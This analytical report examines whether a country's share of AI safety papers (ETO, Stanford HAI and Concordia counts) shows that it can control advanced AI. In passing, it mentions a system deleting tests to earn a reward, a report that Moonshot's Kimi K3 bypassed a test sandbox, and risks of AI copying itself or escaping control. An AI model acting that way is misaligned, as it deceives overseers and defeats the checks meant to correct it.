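# National shares of AI safety research as evidence that a country can control advanced AI

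## What would a national lead in AI safety research be evidence of?

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want with few harmful side effects. Broadly defined, it covers robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual), explainability (whether people can find out why it gave a particular answer), bias, and the possibility that a very capable system might act against its makers' wishes. Frontier safety research is narrower and deals with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as deception and escape from human control. Analysts have counted each country's AI safety papers and tried to count the money behind them. The United States leads China, the United Kingdom and the other countries on both measures.

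If American researchers produce the most work on keeping AI safe, then perhaps American companies are best placed to build it safely, and perhaps the United States can manage the most powerful systems without help. Whether either conclusion follows depends on whether and how developers apply published research to working AI systems.

### Basic terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers intend. This is difficult because developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They train the system by rewarding outputs that look right, then test the result. For example, a system asked to make a computer program pass its tests may repair the program or delete the tests. If the reward depends only on the absence of failed tests, the system earns it either way. Because alignment in this sense is defined by the developer's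 intentions, a well-aligned system can still do harm if its developer wants it to.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Officials use the phrase for events of very different scale. In May 2026 Chinese regulators listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and told developers to get better at blocking an agent's improper behaviour and recovering from it. A 2024 Chinese framework included the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for power, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A badly aligned model need not lead to either outcome if people notice the problem in time and can still switch the model off.

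Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are leading American examples, and Moonshot and Z.AI are among the Chinese companies that have come close. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their models' parameters (the numbers set during training), while Chinese developers have increasingly let anyone download and modify theirs. Some people who write safety papers work at these companies and many do not, but the companies decide how to train a frontier model and when to release it.

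An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models or funds research on their risks. Some have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Testing powerful models is itself risky. Researchers told reporters in September 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, at the British institute.

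### From papers to control

Nobody gets from a count of papers to control of advanced AI in one move. In full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A country's researchers publish more AI safety research than other countries' researchers do, or its funders pay for more of it.
2. So its researchers know more about alignment.
3. So its frontier developers apply that knowledge to the models they build.
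4. So those models stay under human control.
5. So the country does not need its rivals in order to keep control of advanced AI.

A country that publishes more safety research does not necessarily know more about alignment. The field also includes bias and robustness, so many of the papers may not be about alignment. More papers also do not always mean more knowledge, since one method that works would be more useful than a thousand that do not. Knowledge is a national advantage only if it stays in the country, and a laboratory in Beijing can read a Stanford paper on the day it appears. What a company learns and keeps secret may be a real national advantage, but it adds nothing to the count of papers. Spending is even more indirect evidence of knowledge, because a grant pays for researchers' time and cannot guarantee results.

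Even if a country has the knowledge to make AI safer, its developers still have to use it, and safety measures take time and computing power. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk conversation from May 2026, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks to be "nowhere near the level that it is in the US labs". In his account, Chinese companies already carry heavy compliance obligations and do not add voluntary tests on top, whereas American companies have historically faced few obligations and put their energy into voluntary testing. If he is right, the American advantage in practice is real, but it rests on incentives rather than greater knowledge. A new law or stronger commercial competition could change those incentives without changing the publication counts.

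The argument depends most on the next step, from applying the knowledge to keeping control, which assumes that the knowledge is sufficient. A developer can carefully apply every published method and still fail if none of them works on the system it is building. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. One executive's doubt about a hypothetical system proves little, but it comes from inside the leading country, and a larger lead over China would not address it.

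The same step assumes that the problem does not change. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that some people in both countries had "fantasized" about a dominance so great that safety would matter less. He drew the opposite lesson from Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities had alarmed governments that spring. In his view, greater capability brings greater vulnerability. If he is right, knowledge that is enough for this year's models may not be enough for next year's.

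A country whose own models behave well can still be harmed by other countries' models. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, pointed out that a Chinese developer nine months behind would have an equivalent of Mythos in nine months. Just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, raised the concern that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to the summary in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If a Chinese system malfunctioned in that way, the United States would face an emergency however good its own alignment work was, and the reverse is also true. The claim that a country does not need its rivals therefore depends on how the rivals' systems behave as well as its own.

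If each of the four inferences has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% is only an illustration, and it is generous for some of the steps. If any inference fails, the research counts are not a good reason to believe that the country can control advanced AI. The country might still be able to do so, because a single company might find a method that works even in a country with few safety papers.

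### Leading the class and passing the exam

Inferring from a country's lead in safety research that it can control advanced AI conflates two claims. The relative claim is that the country is better at aligning AI than its rivals. The absolute claim is that it is good enough at alignment to keep control of advanced AI by itself.

If two students score 40 and 25 on an exam with a pass mark of 60, the first leads by 15 points but still fails. Students who score 85 and 70 are also 15 points apart, and both pass, so the size of the lead doesn't show whether the leader passed.

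A country's share of the world's AI safety papers would stay the same if every country doubled or halved its output, so the share can't show whether the world's total effort is anywhere near enough. Raw totals of papers or dollars do change with effort, but they don't show how much would be enough either.

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. An American lead in safety papers would be at least a little surprising if American developers were no better at alignment than Chinese ones, so it is some evidence for the relative claim that they are better. The strength of that evidence depends on how well publishing papers reflects knowing how to align AI, and how much of that knowledge developers apply. The lead is very little evidence for the absolute claim that American developers can control advanced AI. Even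 if nobody could, some country would still publish the most safety papers, and the United States, with its large universities and AI companies, would be an obvious candidate. An American lead is not much less likely in that case than if American developers had solved the problem.

Nobody knows how much alignment knowledge a country will need to control advanced AI, and the requirement probably rises as the models improve. A country could know enough without leading in safety research, perhaps because its developers read what the leader's researchers publish.

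### What officials have claimed

American officials have mostly compared the US with other countries, and on AI in general. On 14 May 2026, during President Donald Trump's summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments could hold "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead". *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports the remark, and *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (The Sun Daily, 2026) quotes him calling the Chinese "substantially behind us". He was talking about the technology, since in the same interview he looked forward to a "step-function jump" in the next models from Google and OpenAI.

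Bessent came closer to addressing safety when he said that the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into AI and "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. This assumes that American practices are the ones worth exporting, but leaves open whether they are sufficient. He also did not treat the American lead as a reason to proceed without China, since he described it as the reason China was willing to talk.

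Later remarks also suggest that the administration saw a need for Chinese cooperation despite its confidence in an American lead. On 13 September Trump played down calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November he called his country "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", his administration's preferred word for AI, but also said that "we have to watch it". Bessent had said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The governments had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed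 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

Chinese officials talk less about leading and more about control. At a meeting in Xi'an on 21 August 2026, Sun, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, said that China was improving its laws, regulations and ethical principles "to make sure that AI is safe, secure and controllable" (*Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, 2026). The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, used almost the same words on 15 September. He also said, "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026). He thus rejected the absolute claim for China as much as for the United States.

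Xi had made a similar point in Shanghai on 17 July, saying that AI development should not be "a solo performance by any single country" (Fortune, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Beijing objects to American restrictions on technology sales and wants more say in global rules, so it has reasons to praise cooperation that have nothing to do with alignment. The statements are good evidence of China's public position but weaker evidence of what its officials believe they could manage alone.

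"Controllable" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that in Chinese policy it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official who calls Chinese AI controllable may therefore not be making a claim about alignment. Arcesati identified Xi's July speech as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers abroad understand it.

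None of these remarks, American or Chinese, cites a national share of safety research. If the speakers rely on such shares, they do so implicitly. The closest thing to an argument from counts is *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published on 13 August in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Gu attributed China's confidence in AI partly to an "institutional guarantee that coordinates development and security". They mentioned that six of the world's top ten applicants for generative AI patents are based in China, but as a sign of general strength in AI. On security, they cited government guidelines and an evaluation that put 313 high-risk science and technology questions to 38 Chinese and foreign models. Such an evaluation at least examines how models behave, but a model that refuses to answer dangerous questions in a chat may still escape control when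 it works as an agent.

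## How is AI safety research counted?

Comparing countries' output of AI safety research requires deciding which papers are about AI safety and which country each paper belongs to. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses software for both decisions because there are too many papers for people to read. Its Research Almanac, an online tool, shows the results by country for a recent five-year period.

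### Collecting the papers

The Almanac draws on a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles, which ETO's *Documentation* calls the Merged Academic Corpus. The articles come from five databases: The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and the preprint server arXiv. The Almanac counts preprints and working papers as well as peer-reviewed articles.

The same paper often appears in several of these databases, so the software merges the copies. It treats two records as one article if at least two of these match: the title, the abstract, the list of references and the DOI (a publisher's identification code). One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. The software also merges records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are almost identical.

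Another program then picks out the AI papers. ETO trained it on arXiv, where authors tag their papers by subject and editors correct the tags, and ran it on articles from 2010 onwards that have an English title or abstract. According to ETO's *Documentation* for a public version of the labels, ETO runs the safety classifier only on papers this program selects, so any safety paper it misses is not counted.

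### Defining safety research

There is no agreed definition of AI safety research, so ETO wrote its own. To qualify, a paper must focus on making AI systems do their intended jobs with "minimal adverse side effects" when people use them in the real world. The definition starts from a familiar engineering problem: a system can do well in the laboratory and badly outside it, because real data differ from the training data or because somebody feeds it malicious inputs. It ordinarily includes:

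- robustness, both to unfamiliar data and to inputs that an attacker has designed to mislead the system
- explainability
- reward specification, which means getting a system to pursue goals that its designers find hard to state exactly
- alignment with human values and intentions
- unwanted bias in AI systems or in their training data
- monitoring and control of AI systems, and testing them where people will use them
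- measures on the human side, such as training for users and developers, some kinds of governance, and ways for people and AI systems to work together.

ETO does not count research agendas, surveys of AI researchers, or statistical studies of the safety literature as AI safety research. It also excludes research that uses AI against dangers that exist without AI, such as crime, and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. Papers on public policy usually don't count because they deal with developers' incentives and not directly with how to build or deploy a safer system. If a paper's subject is unclear, ETO's rule is to leave it out.

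Among ETO's borderline cases, a paper arguing that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory for AI developers to adopt probably doesn't count, but a paper on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values probably does. Research on a training method that makes models more accurate in general doesn't count, even though accuracy helps with robustness. When developers haven't stated their intentions, ETO assumes those intentions are lawful and decent. It therefore treats an illegally discriminatory credit-scoring program as malfunctioning, and counts research on correcting it as safety research.

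ETO deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, and warns that readers concerned mainly with longer-term dangers may have a different body of research in mind. It counts a paper on biased credit scores the same as a paper on whether a frontier model deceives its testers.

### From staff judgements to a classifier

ETO reports that its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Some articles came from AI research in general and others from conferences, workshops and code repositories relevant to safety. As a check, other researchers at the Georgetown centre independently labelled 256 of the articles using the same written definition, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. Two people labelling articles by coin toss would agree about half the time.

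Since 2,806 examples are not many for training a classifier, ETO used weak supervision. Its staff wrote rough rules to label articles automatically instead of reading thousands more. A rule might mark every article with "adversarial examples" in its abstract as safety research. Such a rule will often be wrong, but a classifier can learn from many imperfect rules together.

ETO used 83 rules to label articles. Sixty-nine were based on words or patterns in the title, abstract or venue, or on particular publication years, and the other 14 were based on groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept a rule only if at least 74% of the labels it gave were correct. Using publication years makes the count slightly less suitable for studying trends, because it builds in an assumption about when safety research happened.

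ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 and used 15% of the combined set to develop the rules, 15% for validation and 70% for training. In the development portion, 99% of articles received a label from at least one rule, and the rules contradicted each other on about a tenth. ETO combined the rules' output into a single "weak" label for each training article. It then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability that an article belongs to a category.

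ETO reports that the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on validation articles that staff had labelled by hand. Recall is the proportion of true safety papers that the classifier finds, so out of 100 it would find about 80 and miss 20. It would also wrongly include about 29 other papers, for a total of 109. That total is only 9% too high because the two kinds of error largely offset each other, but more than a quarter of the papers in it aren't safety papers.

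These figures may not hold for the whole corpus. ETO also reports an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 76.3% for safety papers and an average of 82.5% over safety and non-safety papers. These scores imply that about three in ten of the hand-labelled validation articles were safety papers, which is surely far more than in AI research at large. Precision depends heavily on this proportion. For example, a classifier might find 80% of safety papers and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 papers, 3,000 of them on safety, it would find 2,400 and add 70 by mistake, for a precision of 97%. If only 300 were on safety, it would find 240 and add 97, for a precision of 71%. But most AI papers look nothing like safety research and should be easier to reject than the ones ETO's staff chose to read. ETO's precision on the full corpus could therefore be higher or lower than 73%.

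### Assigning papers to countries

According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, a paper counts for a country if at least one author lists an organisation there. The author's nationality doesn't matter, so a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts for the United States. ETO's software looks up each organisation's country in a public registry of research organisations. If the organisation isn't listed, a second program tries to infer its country.

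Many papers have authors in several countries. If a paper has one author at a university in Pittsburgh, one in Beijing and one in Oxford, full counting, which ETO uses, credits the United States, China and the United Kingdom with one whole paper each. Fractional counting credits each country with a third of a paper. If a second Pittsburgh researcher joins the paper, the full count doesn't change, but a fractional count that divides credit by author gives the United States a half and the other two countries a quarter each.

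The choice of counting method matters more as joint papers become more common. Suppose the world's safety research consists of ten papers, of which four are purely American, two purely Chinese, one purely British, and three joint papers from all three countries, like the Pittsburgh–Beijing–Oxford paper.

| Country | Full count | Share under full counting | Fractional count | Share under fractional counting |
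|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 70% | 5 | 50% |
| China | 5 | 50% | 3 | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 40% | 2 | 20% |
| Total | 16 | 160% | 10 | 100% |

The United States leads China by 20 percentage points under both counting methods, but it has 1.4 times as many papers as China under full counting and about 1.7 times as many under fractional counting. The British share doubles under full counting because most British papers in the example are joint.

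Shares under full counting can add up to more than 100%, so subtracting the American share from 100% doesn't give the foreign share. Full counting can make the American lead over China look larger or smaller than it is, depending on whom each country's researchers work with. Papers with both American and Chinese authors add equally to both counts, which brings the ratio closer to one, while papers with third countries could move it in either direction. ETO counts only whole papers, so its figures can't show whether the lead is overstated or understated.

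The Almanac also lets users restrict the count to the most-cited tenth of each year's articles. Comparing papers only with others from the same year is sensible, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. The restriction doesn't change how countries receive credit, so a highly cited paper still counts fully for a country that supplied one author out of twenty.

### Which way the errors lean

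The clearest bias comes from language. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard for outsiders to obtain. A Chinese-language article with an English abstract can still count, but only if one of the five databases includes it. Earlier versions of the corpus covered Chinese journals better. Chinese researchers publish in Chinese far more than American researchers do, so the language restriction lowers the Chinese count and raises the American share. The size of this effect is hard to estimate from outside China.

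The same gap probably affects counts of highly cited papers. If a Chinese journal is missing from the databases, so are the citations in its articles. Chinese authors presumably cite other Chinese authors more often than American authors do, which would make Chinese papers look less influential than they are. The size of this effect is also unknown.

Missing affiliations lower every country's share, because ETO may count a paper without them in the world total but not in any country's total. If 400 of the world's 1,000 safety papers have an American author, but 40 of those have no recorded affiliation, the American share appears to be 36% instead of 40%. ETO reports that, across all subjects, 21% of articles in the corpus have no author data and 28% of distinct organisations have no recorded country. The figures for recent AI papers may be better. It is unclear whether the gaps lower China's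 share more than the United States' share, because that depends on which databases and publishers record affiliations badly.

Leaving out unpublished company research probably lowers the American count more than the Chinese one, at least for frontier safety research. If Matt Sheehan is right that American companies test far more for frontier risks than Chinese ones, they probably also have more unpublished results. Safety researchers also put a good deal of their work into blog posts and reports, which a database of scholarly articles is likely to miss. But Chinese companies keep secrets too, and ETO says it has no way of knowing how much hidden research exists. The amount of hidden military research is also unknown, and there is even less evidence about which country has more of it.

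If the classifier's false positives are picked more or less at random from AI papers, they move a country's apparent share of safety research towards its share of all AI research. For example, suppose a country writes 15% of the true safety papers and 35% of all AI papers. If 27% of the papers in the safety count are false positives, its apparent share is about 20% (0.73 × 15% + 0.27 × 35%). False positives would therefore overstate China's share of safety research if its share of all AI research is larger, and understate it if that share is smaller.

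The mistakes may not be random, however. The rules depend heavily on English keywords, so they are more likely to miss papers that describe the same problem in different words. The usual Chinese term for AI safety also covers AI security, so some Chinese authors may write "security" in an English abstract where an American would write "safety", which would lower the Chinese count. The same ambiguity could also lead the classifier to accept ordinary security papers from China, so we don't know whether the Chinese count is too high or too low overall.

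The databases take time to add new papers, and ETO treats the most recent two years as possibly incomplete. If the delay differs between Chinese and American papers, it could cause an apparent change in the lead.

Because of these gaps, ETO advises against using the Almanac alone to decide which country is "ahead" in a technology. The language gap favours the United States, and the omission of unpublished company research probably favours China, but without estimates of either effect, we can't tell which is larger.

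### Two narrower ways of counting

A 2026 classification uses a much narrower definition of safety. It covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: frontier safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities research, which included everything else.

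Only papers in the frontier class count as safety research. The model placed 2,328 papers there, or 4.2% of the total, then sorted them into 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to each paper. The count therefore excludes research on bias, which ETO includes, and much research on explainability, although the frontier class has a subfield for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The line between explaining a model's answers and interpreting its workings is not sharp, and the classification's creators acknowledge that its boundaries are fuzzy. They published the full instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can look up a doubtful case.

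The conferences reject most submissions, so this method excludes much of the weakest work. It also misses workshop papers, preprints that were never accepted, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The classification therefore shows only how far safety has spread within mainstream machine learning. It doesn't break the papers down by country, so it can't be used to check ETO's national shares.

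To count China's frontier research, the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). This is stricter than ETO's rule, under which one author out of twenty is enough. But it requires judgement about what is substantial, and an organisation's research isn't always done in its home country. Concordia listed ByteDance's Responsible AI team among the key Chinese safety groups, even though researchers in the United States had done the relevant work.

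The database includes only research on frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for science. Concordia set this limit to get a clearly defined set of papers, accepting that it would exclude many safety papers on smaller models. It also excluded research on protecting data and model weights from theft, but kept research on attacks that make a model misbehave and on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons. The database's categories are alignment, robustness, monitoring and "systemic safety", which includes watermarking and deepfake detection.

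By this method Concordia found about 130 Chinese papers in thirteen months, with the average rising from six a month over the first seven months to nearly 15 a month over the latest six. Concordia has maintained the database, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced a new edition of the report, with an interactive website, on 14 July 2026. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode from that summer, put the database's recent figure at 50 to 60 papers a month. Some of this growth may come from the rule about frontier models, because when researchers switch from small models to large ones, their safety papers begin to qualify even if they write no more of them.

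Calculating China's share of the world's research requires a database of Chinese papers and a matching count for all other countries. For the United States and other English-speaking countries, the podcast's host had only his own rough estimate of 50 to a few hundred papers a month. Those countries could therefore be publishing anywhere from about as many papers as China to several times as many.

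### How the definition changes the total

The three methods cover different sets of papers, so their totals would differ even if they used the same definition of safety research. Four hypothetical papers that could appear in all three sets show the effect of the definition alone. Each has Chinese authors and an English abstract, and was accepted by one of the three conferences. Applying the written rules gives roughly the following answers.

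| Subject of the paper | ETO | Conference classification | Concordia's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing racial bias from a credit-scoring program | Yes | No | No |
| Explaining a medical-image classifier's diagnoses | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Testing whether a large language model behaves differently when it detects a test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposing how governments should regulate frontier AI | Probably not | Yes | No |

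Three papers count as safety research under ETO's definition, two under the conference classification, and one under Concordia's rules. Although the conference classification is narrower than ETO's definition, it has a subfield for policy and governance, so it can include a regulatory proposal that ETO would probably exclude.

Changing the definition of safety research changes national shares only if countries divide their work differently among subjects. Suppose one country publishes 600 safety papers under a broad definition and another publishes 300. If a sixth of the first country's papers and a third of the second's are about frontier risks, each has 100 papers under a narrow definition that counts only those risks, and the first country's two-to-one lead disappears.

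## How large is each country's share?

American organisations contributed to 21% of the AI safety articles that ETO found for 2019–2024, and Chinese organisations contributed to 12%. These figures use ETO's broad definition of safety and full counting.

| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
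| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 32.0 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 25.5 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 26.9 |

The United States has 1.7 times as many articles as China and more than four times as many as Germany, but its output grew the slowest of the ten countries. China's yearly output more than quadrupled over the period, and India's rose almost sixteenfold from a very low base. If growth was steady, India published between 700 and 1,000 safety articles in 2024, compared with about 600 each for Germany and the United Kingdom, so it probably ranked third by then.

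Americans may write more than a fifth of the world's safety research. The ten shares add up to only 57%, even though full counting includes some papers two or three times. In ETO's table for all AI research, the ten leading countries total 69%. Safety research may be spread more evenly around the world than other AI research, or a larger share of safety papers may lack affiliations. If a quarter of safety papers had no recorded country, the American share of the rest would be 28% and the Chinese share 16%. The United States would still have 1.7 times as many papers as China.

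### Highly cited articles

The American share rises to 30% and the Chinese share to 16% among the most-cited tenth of each year's safety articles. The last column below shows the percentage of each country's safety articles that fall in that top tenth. If citations were spread evenly among countries, every figure in that column would be about 10%.

| Country | Top-cited articles | Share of top-cited articles | Proportion of the country's own articles |
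|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,643 | 30% | 13.9% |
| China | 916 | 16% | 13.5% |
| United Kingdom | 313 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Germany | 264 | 5% | 10.2% |
| Australia | 230 | 4% | 19.4% |
| Canada | 209 | 4% | 14.1% |
| Singapore | 165 | 3% | at least 17.7% |
| India | 100 | 2% | 4.3% |

Singapore isn't among the ten largest producers, so it has at most 931 articles, the total for tenth-placed Japan. The minimum in the table is based on that limit.

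An American safety article is barely more likely than a Chinese one to rank in the top tenth by citations. The American lead among top-cited articles therefore comes almost entirely from publishing more articles. The gap in average citations is larger, at 48.1 per American article and 35.5 per Chinese article, but averages are a worse way to compare influence. Chinese output has grown faster, so Chinese articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. A few heavily cited papers can also raise an average substantially. Google's 119 top-cited articles, for example, average about 540 citations and make up 1% of American safety articles but about 11% of their citations.

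### Universities and companies

Carnegie Mellon University has the most safety articles of any organisation, with 646. Tsinghua University in Beijing has 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences 494, followed by MIT, Stanford and Berkeley with between 412 and 452 each. Seven of the ten largest producers are American. Tsinghua has the most top-cited articles, with 145, and Carnegie Mellon is second with 126, although Carnegie Mellon's average more than twice as many citations.

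Google, which led ETO's previous ranking of all organisations, is almost certainly the company with the most safety articles, 363. Microsoft has 326, IBM 241 and Amazon 194. The leading Chinese companies are Tencent with 162, Alibaba with 125 and Baidu with 76. The six American companies in the top ten have a total of 1,331 articles and the three Chinese companies have 363, a ratio of 3.7 to one. Papers that two companies wrote together count twice in these totals. The ratio is about twice as large as the one between the national totals.

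OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, so neither can have more than Baidu's 76 articles in six years. Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, has 93. Semafor noticed that OpenAI was not a major contributor in an earlier version of the count. Article counts are a poor guide to who can align frontier models, since they put IBM and Bosch ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. The databases largely miss OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal tests and blog posts.

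### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

ETO has reported national shares for three overlapping six-year periods. The first row below comes from *The state of global AI safety research*, the second from *Still a drop in the bucket*, and the third from the current Almanac. Each ratio is the American figure divided by the Chinese one.

| Period | US, all | China, all | Ratio | US, top-cited | China, top-cited | Ratio |
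|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 3.3 | 58% | 20% | 2.9 |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 2.5 | 44% | 18% | 2.4 |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 1.7 | 30% | 16% | 1.8 |

At first sight, the American share has almost halved while China's has stood still. Some of that fall comes from changes in the data.

ETO found about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023, and the American share of 30% comes to about 13,500. Its current American total for 2019–2024 is only 11,829. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total. Instead it fell by about 1,700, so ETO no longer counts at least that many articles that it used to count for the United States. Google also dropped from first place among all organisations to seventh, although the two periods have five of their six years in common.

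ETO rebuilt its data between those editions, according to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. A new process for matching authors to organisations added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and ETO warned that some publication counts would fall as a result. ETO also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications, a loss it found fairly uniform across regions and fields. A uniform 7% loss would reduce 13,500 American articles to about 12,600, so it can't explain the whole fall. Corrected affiliations are the most likely explanation for the rest. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures build on the new affiliation data.

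The earlier drop, from 40% to 30%, probably has a different explanation. The world total rose from about 30,000 to 45,000 articles when the period covered moved forward by one year. The American, Chinese and European shares added up to 71% in the first edition, but the three regions account for only about 38% of the 15,000 extra articles. Either safety research spread to the rest of the world very quickly, or ETO had no country data for many of the new papers, which alone would lower the American share.

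The ratio of American to Chinese articles is more reliable than either country's share because it doesn't depend on the world total. If missing affiliations remove the same proportion of both countries' papers, the ratio stays the same. Two reports from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI provide a test of this. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 669 American and 268 Chinese papers on responsible AI at six leading conferences in 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* gave 788 and 322 for the same year and conferences, although the total number of papers was still 1,278. Both national counts rose by about a fifth, but the ratio only fell from 2.50 to 2.45.

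A ratio can still change because a correction affects one country more than the other. ETO's implied American count fell between the last two editions while its Chinese count rose from about 5,400 to 6,772, so the drop in the ratio from 2.5 to 1.7 probably exaggerates how quickly China caught up. The data for AI research as a whole also suggest that a general revision explains only part of the drop. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gave the United States 18% and China 25% of all AI articles for 2017–2022, and the current figures are 14% and 25%. The American-to-Chinese ratio fell by about a fifth for AI in general, compared with almost half for safety.

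### How close was China by 2024?

Growth rates from a single edition are better evidence of the trend than comparisons between editions, because ETO applies the same classifier and affiliation data to every year within an edition. These growth rates can also give a rough estimate of the lead in each year.

American output rose by 66% from 2019 to 2024, or 10.7% a year if growth was steady. At that rate, output over the six years adds up to 7.85 times the first year's, so a total of 11,829 articles implies about 1,510 in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024. Chinese output grew by 365%, or 36% a year, which implies about 460 articles in 2019 and 2,130 in 2024. The second row assumes instead that each country's annual output rose by a fixed number of articles every year.

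| Assumption | US, 2019 | China, 2019 | Ratio | US, 2024 | China, 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth | 1,510 | 460 | 3.3 | 2,500 | 2,130 | 1.2 |
| Constant yearly increase | 1,480 | 400 | 3.7 | 2,460 | 1,860 | 1.3 |

These numbers are calculated rather than taken from ETO's yearly counts. Under either assumption, the lead shrank from a ratio of more than 3 to roughly 1.2–1.3, a decline that the average of 1.7 for the whole period does not show.

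The estimate for 2024 depends on when China's growth happened. If American growth was steady but all of China's came in 2024, China was already ahead that year, with an American-to-Chinese ratio of 0.8. If all of China's growth came in 2020, the ratio in 2024 was still 1.9. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show that a total and a growth rate leave the 2024 ratio very uncertain. The databases also have yet to add some recent papers. If the two trends in the table continue, China would move ahead in 2025 with constant percentage growth, or around 2030 with constant yearly increases.

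In Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers at six conferences, China was well ahead in 2025, with 812 papers to 394 for the United States. Singapore had 112, the United Kingdom 103, Hong Kong (which Stanford HAI counts separately) 98, and Canada 54. Four of the conferences cover AI or machine learning in general, and two cover ethics and fairness. Stanford HAI selected the papers by keyword, and its definition of responsible AI includes privacy and data governance as well as fairness, explainability and safety. Of the 1,521 papers it found for 2025, 641 dealt with security and safety, but the national counts don't separate those from the rest.

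This is the best evidence that the American lead in published research has ended, but the size of the change is hard to believe. In one year, the American count halved and China's rose to two and a half times its previous level, while the total grew by 19%. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. But China was already ahead in ETO's count of all AI articles for 2017–2022, so that lead can't explain why China overtook the United States in responsible AI only in 2025. Stanford HAI had also just revised both countries' 2024 counts by nearly a fifth. Both sources suggest that China is catching up quickly, but another count is needed to confirm that it was publishing twice as much as the United States by 2025. The United States still has the larger total at these conferences for 2019–2025.

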